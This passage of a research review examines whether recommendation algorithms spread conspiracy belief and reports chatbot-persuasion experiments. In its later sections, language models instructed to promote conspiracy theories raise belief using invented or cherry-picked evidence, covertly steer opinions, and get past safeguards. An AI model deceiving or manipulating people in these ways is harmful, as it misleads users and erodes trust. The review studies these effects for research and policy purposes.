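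Piccardi's team targeted the posts most likely to affect the outcome it measured, which may be why it found an effect within days. Guess's chronological feed also reduced uncivil posts on Facebook, but it increased political content and changed everything else in the feed too. If targeting matters for conspiracy beliefs as well, an experiment that moved only conspiracy posts up or down might find an effect that broader feed changes have missed. But Piccardi's experiment measured how people felt about the other party, and feelings may change faster than beliefs about what happened.

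### False claims and conspiracy belief

Most of the outcomes so far are only distantly related to conspiracy belief. In the X experiment, the closest measure concerns the investigations into Trump. It combines several descriptions of them, including that they were an attempt to stop his campaign. Some people who agreed may have had a plot in mind, but others may have thought only that the prosecutors were openly partisan.

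Yu and colleagues recorded whether people watched channels on lists of conspiracy, QAnon and extremist channels, and asked them to judge true and false claims about current events. Steering YouTube towards news changed neither their viewing of those channels nor their judgments. This suggests that adding news to someone's recommendations does little to replace conspiracy videos, at least over two weeks. The study didn't examine what happens when YouTube recommends more conspiracy videos, which would more directly test the complaint against it.

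Removing reshared posts from Facebook likewise had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought factual claims were, or on whether they considered the election legitimate. Nyhan's team found no effect on beliefs about misconduct in the election, which are fairly close to the theory that Democrats stole it. But the team's experiment barely changed how much misinformation people saw. Sources that Facebook had caught repeatedly posting misinformation supplied 0.76% of what the comparison group saw and 0.55% of what the treated group saw. That is about two posts a day compared with about one and a half, so we wouldn't expect a visible change in belief even if the posts were persuasive.

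The best sign of an effect on such beliefs comes from the deactivation experiment. Allcott and colleagues asked people to judge true and false stories that had circulated widely while the accounts were off. People who had left Facebook were less likely to believe three of the false ones: that millions of fraudulent ballots were cast in the 2020 election, that evidence on Hunter Biden's laptop proved his father had taken bribes from foreign powers, and that Joe Biden is a paedophile. The claim about ballots is close to a conspiracy theory, since fraud on that scale would probably have to be organized in secret. The other two accuse a powerful man of hidden crimes, and are similar to accusations central to QAnon.

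The experiment may have avoided the weakness of other switch-off experiments because these stories were new. Many people in the comparison group probably first saw them on Facebook, while those who had left did not, so for these stories the comparison is closer to switching Facebook on than to switching it off.

The effect was small and may not be real. Leaving Facebook improved people's overall ability to tell true stories from false ones by 0.042 standard deviations, about a fourteenth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. This result did not meet the team's threshold for significance after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The results for single claims come from a secondary analysis. People who left Facebook also tended to answer the survey earlier than the comparison group. A difference of a few days may have affected what people had heard, because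 Trump was repeating claims of fraud in the two weeks after the election.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that recommendations were responsible, because deactivation removed friends, groups and advertisements along with the algorithm. Those who left Facebook also did worse at recognizing recent news events, by 0.098 standard deviations, more than twice the size of the improvement on false stories. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports a similar experiment during France's 2022 presidential election, also found that people who left Facebook knew less about the news.

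Allcott's team separately asked people whether American elections are conducted without fraud, and leaving Facebook had no significant effect on their answers. So Facebook may have made some people more likely to believe a particular story about millions of ballots without making them more suspicious of elections in general. Perhaps most of the people who believed the story already distrusted elections, and Facebook only gave them a new reason to.

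## What could the studies have missed?

Most experiments on feeds have found small effects or none, but algorithms could have mattered in ways these experiments would miss. They may have done most of their harm before 2019, converted only a few people, or worked slowly over years. They may also have changed society as a whole, including the people in an experiment's comparison group.

### Before 2019

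Almost all the strong studies examine platforms that had already responded to criticism. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger calls a 2020 study of Instagram's feed, published in 2023, "already historical". For Facebook's earlier years, some of the best evidence comes from its own staff.

In May 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported on a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook. Lee had found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on Facebook. According to the presentation, 64% of all the times people joined extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendation tools, mainly the features that suggest groups to users.

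In the summer of 2019 another Facebook researcher created an account for an invented user, Carol Smith. Carol was a conservative mother from North Carolina who was interested in politics, parenting and Christianity, and she followed Fox News and Donald Trump. NBC News reported in 2021, from leaked documents, that Facebook recommended QAnon groups to her within two days, although she had shown no interest in conspiracy theories. She didn't join them, but within a week her feed was full of groups and pages that broke Facebook's rules.

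Recommending a group may do more to spread conspiracy belief than recommending a video. Someone may soon forget a single moon-hoax video, but if they join a moon-hoax group, its posts can appear in their feed every day, and they meet people who will answer their doubts. Neither the YouTube audits nor the experiments on feeds isolated the effect of group recommendations.

Still, the 64% has the same weakness as YouTube's figure of 70% of viewing time. It describes how people reached the groups, not how many would have found them without recommendations. It also concerns extremism rather than conspiracy belief. Carol was only one account, and because it was a sock puppet, it could not show whether recommendations change a real user's beliefs.

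The polls on QAnon began too late to show how belief in it first spread. QAnon started on 4chan in October 2017, and by the first poll, in August 2019, 5% of the country already believed in it. That share hardly changed through May 2021, which seems to count against a large effect, but only for the period the polls covered.

Interviews with people who believe the earth is flat provide more direct evidence about belief. Asheley Landrum, then at Texas Tech University, and her colleagues interviewed 30 people at flat-earth conferences in 2017 and 2018. The Guardian reported in 2019 that all but one said they had not thought the earth was flat two years before and had changed their minds after watching YouTube videos. The exception had heard about the theory from his daughter and son-in-law, who had seen it on YouTube. Most had been watching videos about other conspiracies, such as September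 11 or the moon landings, when YouTube suggested one about the flat earth. Some had watched only to debunk the theory.

Landrum's team interviewed only people committed enough to attend a conference, relied on their memories, and had no comparison group of people who saw the same videos and weren't convinced. Most of the interviewees already liked conspiracy videos, which fits a demand-side explanation. But they weren't necessarily looking for this particular theory. It's hard to believe that many of them would have become flat-earthers in the same two years without YouTube, though some might have found the videos by searching or through friends. I think this is good evidence that recommendations gave some existing conspiracy theorists another theory, but weak evidence that they turned people with no such interest into conspiracy theorists.

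### One person in a thousand

A recommendation system could also convert too small a share of its users for an experiment to detect, but still convert many people in total. Suppose it turns one user in 1,000 into a lasting believer in some theory. A trial with 2,500 people in the treated group would produce 2.5 converts on average. The same rate among 250 million users would produce 250,000.

The trial was too small to detect those two or three additional believers. If 5% of participants would believe the theory anyway, each group of 2,500 will contain about 125 believers, and the two groups will typically differ by about 15 by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.1%, researchers would need about 750,000 people in each group. The Facebook experiments by Guess's and Nyhan's teams each had about 23,000 participants.

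Averages hide rare effects in the same way. Suppose one person in 1,000 shifts their views by four standard deviations, an enormous change, and nobody else shifts. The average shifts by 0.004 standard deviations. One of the most precise of these experiments, by Allcott and colleagues, could rule out only effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations on people's views on issues.

This arithmetic shows that the trials can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000, but it isn't evidence that any conversions happened. The trial results are equally consistent with a rate of one in a million, which would give 250 converts, and with zero. The higher rate would need other evidence, such as records showing that people who became believers had received more recommendations beforehand than similar people who didn't become believers.

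The limited evidence suggests that a minority sees very different information from everyone else. The sociologist Chris Bail, who thinks people greatly exaggerate the power of platforms, puts the share of people in a real echo chamber at only 3 to 5% in Columbia Journalism Review's *Have the dangers of social media been overstated* (2022). That would still be roughly 8 to 13 million American adults. But this figure describes what people see, and many of them probably chose to see it.

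The harm from 250,000 converts would depend on what they do. It would be slight if they mostly posted about the shape of the earth, but serious if a few hundred of them turned violent or stopped treating a child's illness. Surveys of average belief would not detect that harm.

### Effects that build up over years

The longest of the feed experiments lasted about three months, while many people have used ranked feeds for more than a decade. Whether small effects add up to a large one depends mainly on how quickly they fade. If a feed moves someone by *e* each quarter, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives into the next quarter, the total after *n* quarters is:

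Total = e × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Suppose *e* is 0.02 standard deviations, too small for most of the experiments to detect. If half of the effect remains after each quarter, the total after ten years is 0.04. If 90% remains, the total is about 0.20. If nothing fades, it is 40 × 0.02, or 0.80, which would move someone from the 50th percentile of the group to the 79th. A three-month experiment would give nearly the same result in all three cases.

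The best evidence for lasting influence is the X experiment, in which people kept following activists they had found through the algorithm. A belief may also last longer once a person has friends who share it, as people at a flat-earth conference do.

Williams replies that persuasion usually has small effects that tend to decay, which would put *r* well below 1. The surveys partly support him. If feeds had moved most users 0.80 standard deviations towards conspiracy thinking, average conspiracy thinking in the United States would have risen sharply during the 2010s, but it stayed about level. A slow build-up in a small minority would be much harder to detect.

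### Effects that reach the comparison group

The treated and comparison groups in an experiment live in the same country, so comparing them misses any effect that algorithms have on everyone.

Imagine that 6% of people would believe in the moon hoax if no platform ranked its feed, and that 10% do now. One of the four extra percentage points comes from what people see in their own feeds. The other three come from friends, podcasters and politicians who found the theory in their own feeds and passed it on. If researchers give half of their participants a chronological feed for long enough, belief in that half falls to 9%. The researchers will report an effect of one point, when the true effect of ranking is four.

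*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes this argument in general terms. Randomized trials assume that changing one person's treatment leaves the others unaffected, but people on social media affect one another, often through algorithms. The paper concludes that trials probably underestimate the effects, and that researchers should not dismiss observational evidence. Munger notes that the academics who worked with Meta also warned that their design couldn't measure "general equilibrium" effects, meaning what would happen if everyone's feed changed and everyone adjusted. He complains that such warnings amount to admitting that the study doesn't answer the question readers care about.

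The missing effect could also lower conspiracy belief. When a hoax spreads, journalists debunk it, teachers warn about it and platforms change their rules, and those responses reach both groups. We can't tell from a trial whether the shared effect raises or lowers belief.

Recommendation algorithms could plausibly have caused harm in several ways that the studies may have missed. Creators make more of whatever the platform rewards, as Munger argues about YouTube. Believers who would once have been alone in their towns find one another; the first large flat-earth conferences took place after flat-earth videos had spread. Politicians may respond to a minority that is loud online. Marjorie Taylor Greene had promoted QAnon in videos before she won a seat in Congress in 2020, although her voters had many other reasons to choose a Republican.

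National surveys can detect influence that the trials miss, because they cover the whole population, however the influence reached people. They show no general rise in conspiracy belief, so a large effect on the national number of believers is unlikely unless something else offset it. Algorithms could still have changed how believers organize or how much attention politicians pay to them.

### Williams and Witkin

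In 2025 Williams and Nathan Witkin argued directly over what these gaps mean. Williams made his case in *Scapegoating the Algorithm* and in *The Case Against Social Media is Weaker Than You Think*, which disputes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the warnings about social media had come true and that "we all live in the wreckage". Witkin (2025), who studies social media and AI at New York University, answered in *The Case Against Social Media Is Stronger Than You Think* that the case "has, if anything, been understated". Both men are mainly concerned with American politics and public knowledge as a whole, of which conspiracy belief is one part.

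Williams's first premise is that the problems are older than the platforms. He cites a 1964 estimate that about 70% of voters couldn't say which party controlled Congress, and he points to the Salem witch trials and the Satanic panic of the late twentieth century. Polarization began to rise decades before Facebook, as the parties realigned over civil rights. Partisan radio and cable news grew after 1987, when the Reagan administration stopped requiring broadcasters to treat controversial subjects fairly.

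This shows that such problems can arise without social media, though Williams himself says that social media may still have added to them. Witkin puts more weight on what has changed since the platforms spread. He accepts that the 2008 financial crisis played a part but doubts that it mattered as much as social media. Nobody can tell from the dates alone which mattered more, because smartphones, the crisis and the platforms all arrived within a few years of each other.

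Williams also points out that the trends don't follow social media use. Levi Boxell and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2016 polarization rose most among older Americans, who used social media least. Boxell also led a study of 12 rich countries over four decades, which found that affective polarization rose most in the United States and fell in half of the countries, including while social media was spreading.

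The comparison by age is weaker evidence if algorithms also affect people who don't use social media. A 75-year-old who has never opened Twitter may watch a television host who spends all day on it. The comparison between countries is harder to explain away, because television hosts and politicians in those countries use the same platforms. Social media might do harm only in combination with something else, such as America's two-party system, but then it is at most part of the explanation. Witkin also questions the measure itself. Research on affective polarization treats the country as neatly divided into Democrats and Republicans, and he stresses the growing number of Americans who call themselves independents. Someone who comes to despise both parties and decides that a hidden elite controls them might not be counted as polarized.

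Williams relies on the experiments for his third premise. Besides the studies of feeds and deactivation, he cites one that removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) covers 36,906 Facebook users and about 26,000 Instagram users. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate. Williams concedes that the Meta experiments were short and took place after the company had changed its platforms in response to criticism, and that nobody can test what would happen if a whole society gave up social media for years.

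That last concession considerably limits what the experiments show. They are strong evidence that one person's feed, over a few months in 2020, did little to change that person's political attitudes, but much weaker evidence about the effects of everyone's feeds over a decade, which is what Yudkowsky and Witkin are complaining about.

Finally, Williams argues that people are hard to persuade. He draws on Hugo Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday*, which documents how often propaganda has failed, especially when it contradicted what its audience already believed. People also choose much of what they see. The social scientist Sacha Altay says they "jump in and dig" rather than fall into rabbit holes.

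Witkin suggests that social media has radicalized elites, such as politicians and commentators, which could be true even if the public isn't gullible. These elites are few and spend far more time online than most voters, and no survey of the public or experiment on ordinary users would detect a change in them. Williams partly agrees. He thinks conspiracy theories matter more among political elites than they used to, but he and Witkin differ over how much of that to blame on the platforms. Their disagreement is hard to resolve because researchers can't randomly assign politicians to go without social media. Trump, for example, built much of his following on Twitter, but he had also been a television star for years.

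In another essay, *The Leviathan, the Hand, and the Maelstrom*, Witkin goes further and argues that social media and smartphones are wearing away the unspoken knowledge people need to form bonds, learn and cooperate politically. He says this work is at an early stage. If he is right, the damage would not show up in answers to questions about the moon landings. But it is hard to say what evidence would prove him wrong.

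Williams says he is moderately confident that social media isn't the primary cause of America's troubles with truth, and very confident that it isn't the only one. The evidence supports him on the number of people who believe conspiracy theories, but neither he nor Witkin has evidence about elites that could convince the other.

### Farrell on what people think others think

In *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell describes an article he wrote with Cosma Shalizi to push back against blaming everything wrong with social media, and with American democracy, on algorithms that maximize engagement. In *We're getting the social media crisis wrong* (2025), he argues that social media still does serious damage, mostly in ways other than persuading people of falsehoods.

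He starts from the fact that nobody can directly see what millions of citizens want and believe. We rely on elections, opinion polls and now social media to show us, and each of these influences the public it describes. People notice which views seem common on their own side and change what they say, whom they join and whom they fear. So if a platform shows a distorted picture of the public, people will act on it even if their own beliefs stay the same.

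Farrell compares this to online pornography. Most viewers pay nothing, so companies study the few who do pay and produce what they like. Everyone else then gets a false idea of what other people want. He thinks political feeds distort our view of the public in a similar way, and that their owners can add further distortions. At the start of 2025, he writes, Elon Musk was using X to push British politics back towards a two-decade-old scandal. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel similarly compares social media to a funhouse mirror in a lecture published by Lloyd (2026) in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror*.

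This would mean that the number of conspiracy believers could stay level while their influence grew. Suppose 5% of a party's voters believe in a secret ring of child traffickers but write a third of the posts that its politicians read. A candidate who thinks they are a third of the voters will avoid offending them, and other voters may repeat the theory to show loyalty. Farrell discusses a similar case from before X's current feed, in which many Republicans who told pollsters that Barack Obama was secretly a Muslim did not believe it in the way they believed that water is wet.

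Most Americans think conspiracy belief has grown, though surveys show no general rise. Algorithms may not be the cause of this misperception. Williams cites research by Altay and Alberto Acerbi, who found that the best predictor of alarm about misinformation is the belief that distant people, unlike one's friends and family, fall for it easily. News stories about rabbit holes could have encouraged that belief as much as any feed did.

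In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), Williams argues that editors and broadcasters used to keep many popular opinions out of sight, and that social media has revealed them and made them more respectable. He and Farrell agree that social media has changed how people see the public, but disagree about whether the new picture is more accurate. In 1966, half of Americans already believed that Kennedy was killed in a plot, so Williams is right that conspiracy theories were popular long before social media. Researchers could test whether the new picture is more accurate by asking people how many of their fellow citizens hold a belief, comparing the guesses with polls, and then changing what some of them see on social media. Farrell offers no such measurements, and he presents his account as a reading of social theory and current events that people should treat sceptically.

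## Can a chatbot talk people into a conspiracy theory?

A chatbot can write a new argument for one person and answer that person's objections, whereas a recommendation system can only choose from what people have already made. When researchers told a chatbot to promote a conspiracy theory, it raised belief in that theory by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and some newer models raised it by more. But the participants were already unsure about the theory, and nobody knows how long the increase would have lasted. These experiments measured conspiracy belief itself, unlike most of the experiments on feeds.

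### Talking people out of a theory

The method comes from research on talking people out of conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described a theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, summarized this in one sentence, and the participant rated the sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who gave it at least 50.

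About 60% of them, chosen at random, then discussed the theory with the same model, which had instructions to persuade them it was wrong. The rest talked to it about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Afterwards everyone rated the sentence again.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than among the comparison group. Of those who had discussed it, 27.4% ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. In the second experiment, the fall was 12.3 points. Even people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world lowered their ratings by about six points.

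The team asked people from the first experiment again how strongly they believed the theory, after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. About 14% didn't answer the follow-up, but if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Belief in theories that the conversation had not covered also fell by about three points, and most of that drop remained two months later.

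A professional fact-checker looked at 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The conversation did not reduce these participants' belief, which is reassuring, but they made up only 1.2% of cases.

*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts of these conversations and describes participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and her co-authors worry that arguing with such people could strengthen their belief. Costello's team estimated that belief fell on average in every subgroup it examined, but a few people within a subgroup may still have become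 more convinced.

### The facts or the machine

Perhaps people changed their minds because they think of computers as neutral. If so, a chatbot's influence would depend on its reputation. If the arguments were the reason instead, anyone who controls what a chatbot argues might be able to move belief in either direction.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by telling some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. All 955 talked to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Of these, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory and 449 discussed some other belief that most experts reject. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about ten points, and the label made no detectable difference. But the deception only partly worked. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner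 in words that clearly implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

A later experiment on COVID-19 theories did find that belief fell more when people thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 13.8 points among these participants and by 7.9 among those who knew they were talking to a chatbot. But the team excluded 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human, and made no similar exclusion from the AI group. The 87 resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been more suspicious and harder to persuade, so the true difference may be smaller. Neither experiment suggests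 that people changed their minds because they were talking to a machine.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested other explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. These are some results from the first of its two experiments, which had 1,290 participants:

| What the chatbot did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Argued with facts, as in the 2024 experiments | 10.9 |
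| Gave facts without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Gave answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Argued after participants had learned it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Argued in what participants understood to be a debate | 11.9 |
| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did reliably worse than the first. The experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than about six points, so some of the other changes may matter a little. The chatbot without evidence told more stories and appealed more to empathy, and people mostly kept their beliefs.

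In the second experiment, a full conversation with the newer GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message written for the participant lowered it by 11.8, and a chat about something unrelated lowered it by 1.4. A chatbot therefore doesn't need a long exchange to change someone's mind, since one tailored message had most of the effect of a full conversation.

### Talking people into a theory

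Some of the same researchers then tested whether a chatbot could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. They ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans in total. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for their belief and doubt. The researchers kept only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against each person's theory. A typical conversation lasted five or six minutes.

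The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and instructions that allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. OpenAI's standard public model gave similar results, so its safeguards did little to prevent it from persuading people of the theory.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate claims. It still lowered belief by 11.2 points when it argued against a theory, but it raised belief by only 4.8 when it argued for one. Part of the reason is that the model did not always do what they asked. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really try. It often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these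 conversations. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.8, belief must have risen by about eight points in the rest:

(4.8 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 8.1

So the 4.8 understates how persuasive a chatbot is when it follows the instruction and tries to promote a theory with accurate claims, though it is still less persuasive than one allowed to make claims up.

A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four newer models under instructions that again allowed invented evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when arguing for the theory, xAI's Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points among people it was supposed to convince. A company can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, though the other three companies tested had not.

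Claude, the most persuasive model, also had the lowest rate of false claims among the three that cooperated. About 41% of the factual claims it made in support of a theory were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Persuasion didn't increase with the rate of false claims, but the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that false claims don't help persuade people.

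People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, whether the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory or against it, while people who used AI often changed theirs less. Political views made no reliable difference. The effect also varied by theory. One group heard the case for a theory and the other heard the case against it. The gap between the two groups' belief changes was 38.7 points for the theory that September 11 was an inside job and 18.3 points for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51, the secret air base in Nevada.

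### How true statements can mislead

Suppose a chatbot tries to persuade Marta that the moon landings were faked, but may say only true things. It can tell her that the flag seems to ripple in the film, that the sky in the photographs has no stars, and that NASA erased the original data tapes of the first moonwalk. It leaves out that a rod held up the flag and astronauts set it swinging as they planted it, that a camera set for a sunlit surface can't pick up faint stars, and that recordings of the television broadcast survive.

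Marta goes wrong because she treats the three facts as a fair sample of the evidence. Imagine that 20 facts bear on the question, 3 of which make a hoax look twice as likely and 17 of which make it look half as likely. If Marta starts undecided, with odds of 1 to 1, and hears all 20, the odds of a hoax become:

2³ × (1/2)¹⁷ = 1/16,384

If she hears only the three true statements that favour a hoax, the odds become 2³, or 8 to 1, and she should be 89% sure there was a hoax. She has reasoned correctly but reached a false conclusion, because she doesn't know how the chatbot chose the statements.

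This makes it hard for a fact-checker to help her, because each claim is true when checked on its own. Even in the first experiment, where the model was free to make things up, most of the claims in favour of the theories were accurate. Belief still rose by 10.7 points in the quarter of that experiment's conversations with the most accurate claims. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random, so the theories in those conversations may have had more true facts in their favour.

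The same technique can also persuade people of something true. A chatbot that argues against a conspiracy theory selects its facts too, and the listener can't easily tell whether it or a chatbot arguing for the theory has selected them fairly.

### People who were already unsure

A participant who began at 50 and moved by the average amount in the first experiment would have ended at about 64, still closer to "uncertain" than to "definitely true".

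The participants also had to name a theory that they half believed, so someone who had never wondered about the moon landings, or who was sure they happened, could not have chosen that theory. We therefore can't learn from these experiments whether a chatbot could turn someone with no interest in conspiracy theories into a conspiracy theorist. The main accusation against YouTube was that it did this, and the evidence for it was weak. The participants were more like the flat-earthers who already liked conspiracy videos and then came to believe another theory.

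The starting range also makes the effect look larger when researchers state it in standard deviations, the unit that most of the feed experiments used. In that unit, the rise of 13.7 points becomes 1.18. The calculation divides the change in points by the spread of people's answers before the conversation, so the spread must have been about 11.6 points:

13.7 / 11.6 ≈ 1.18

The spread was that small because the researchers had excluded everyone below 25 or above 75. If the starting answers had covered the whole scale evenly, the spread would have been about 29 points, and the same rise would have come to 0.47. The 2024 experiments had a similar problem because they excluded everyone below 50. The difference between 1.18 and the 0.12 by which X's algorithm moved political opinions therefore doesn't show that a chatbot is ten times as powerful. Points on the scale are a better guide, but they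 can't be converted into an effect on political opinions either.

There was also no group that had a neutral conversation. The researchers decided at random which side the chatbot argued, so we can be confident that the chatbot caused the 25.8-point gap between the two groups in the first experiment. We can be less sure how much of that gap came from raising belief and how much from lowering it. If thinking about the theory for five minutes would by itself have raised belief by three points, the chatbot's arguments for the theory raised belief by only 10.7 points, and its arguments against the theory lowered belief by 15.1.

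The error is probably small, since belief moved by only 1.4 points after the unrelated chats in *Just the Facts*. But the people in those chats already believed their conspiracy theory at the start, and they talked about cats or firefighters instead of the theory. An error of two or three points would be small compared with a 13.7-point rise, but it could account for about half of the 4.8-point rise in the experiment with accurate claims.

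In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After conversations against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After conversations in favour, it rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

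The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where sharing something false could damage their reputation. The new belief may instead have been shallow. Someone who moves a slider from 50 to 70 after an impressive argument may not want to defend that argument to his friends. Either way, these people would probably do less to spread a theory than its existing believers do. However, the posts were imaginary, because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories.

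### Who would have this conversation?

The researchers told the chatbot which side to argue and paid people to talk to it. Both conditions make the effect larger than most users would experience. These experiments don't test whether chatbots also strengthen false beliefs when nobody has told them to persuade.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show that the setting can greatly affect how persuasive a chatbot is. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, it argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation about the same policy at the end of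 the study moved other participants' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

The hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. But even among those who did see the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A brief aside in a chat about household budgets seems to persuade people much less than a conversation devoted to the subject. People also noticed the attempt to persuade them, rating the chatbot as more biased than the comparison group did, and they were less willing to keep using it.

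This experiment measured opinions on basic income, which few people open a chatbot to discuss. But someone who already suspects a conspiracy may well ask about it, so the chatbot would not have to introduce the subject unprompted. The people who ask are probably few and already interested, much like the subscribers who did most of the viewing of extremist channels on YouTube.

The same limit applies to using chatbots against conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues doubted that many committed believers would choose to talk to a chatbot that argues with them. People who want to hear that they are right might prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, if they can find one.

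### How long would the belief last?

After the chatbot promoted a theory, participants learned that it might have lied. In a second conversation, an ordinary version of GPT-4o read the transcript of the first and rebutted each false claim. On average, participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

It's good news that a correction can undo the damage so thoroughly, but everyone in the experiment received one within minutes, and it addressed the exact claims they had just heard. Outside an experiment, someone talked into a theory may not see a correction for months, and may not listen when they do.

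The researchers had little choice, since it would be wrong to send people home believing something false that they had been paid to listen to. As a result, nobody has measured how long a conspiracy belief lasts after a chatbot implants it. The two-month result from 2024 is about beliefs that a chatbot had weakened.

The closest evidence is mixed. Corrections seem to last fairly well. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), ten days after discussing a common misconception with a chatbot that corrected it, people believed it 29 points less than people who had had a neutral chat. After two months, the difference was still 20 points. Changes in attitudes seem to fade more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which mainly compares AI with human persuaders, an effect of 12.9 points right after the conversation had shrunk to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people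 again, typically ten months later.

If an implanted conspiracy belief lasted as well as the corrections did in 2024, nearly all of the 13.7 points would remain after two months. If it faded like those attitudes, about two points would remain after ten months. Any estimate of harm therefore depends heavily on how quickly the belief fades.

Either result is plausible. After a chatbot talks someone out of believing that the moon landings were faked, teachers, newspapers and most of his friends will agree with his new opinion. A person it talks into that belief will hear the opposite from nearly everyone, which should weaken the belief. But he may also start looking for more about it, and YouTube may then recommend more, as it did to the accounts in Schellingerhout's audit.

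## How persuasive is AI compared with people, and how long do the effects last?

In text conversations about politics, the best AI models now persuade people more than champion debaters do. Right after a conversation, AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters moved them by about 8. Five to ten months later, only about 2 points of AI's effect remained, and the debaters' effect was too small to detect. These experiments include the longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far, but they measured political opinions and donations, not conspiracy belief.

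### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

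Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

The team also trained models to persuade. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the team's software predicted would persuade the listener most. This added 2.3 points to the open models' original effect of 7.3 points. A model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a company can't prevent others from building a persuasive model by restricting its own best one.

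Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added only about 0.4 points. Many people have feared this kind of targeting since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for it after the 2016 elections. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence made more difference. Those models moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models that tried to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than either.

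However, the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were mostly accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of settings had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims made with those settings were inaccurate.

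The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the team told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A chatbot may make false claims because it runs out of good ones when it has to produce 25 in a few minutes.

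### Elections

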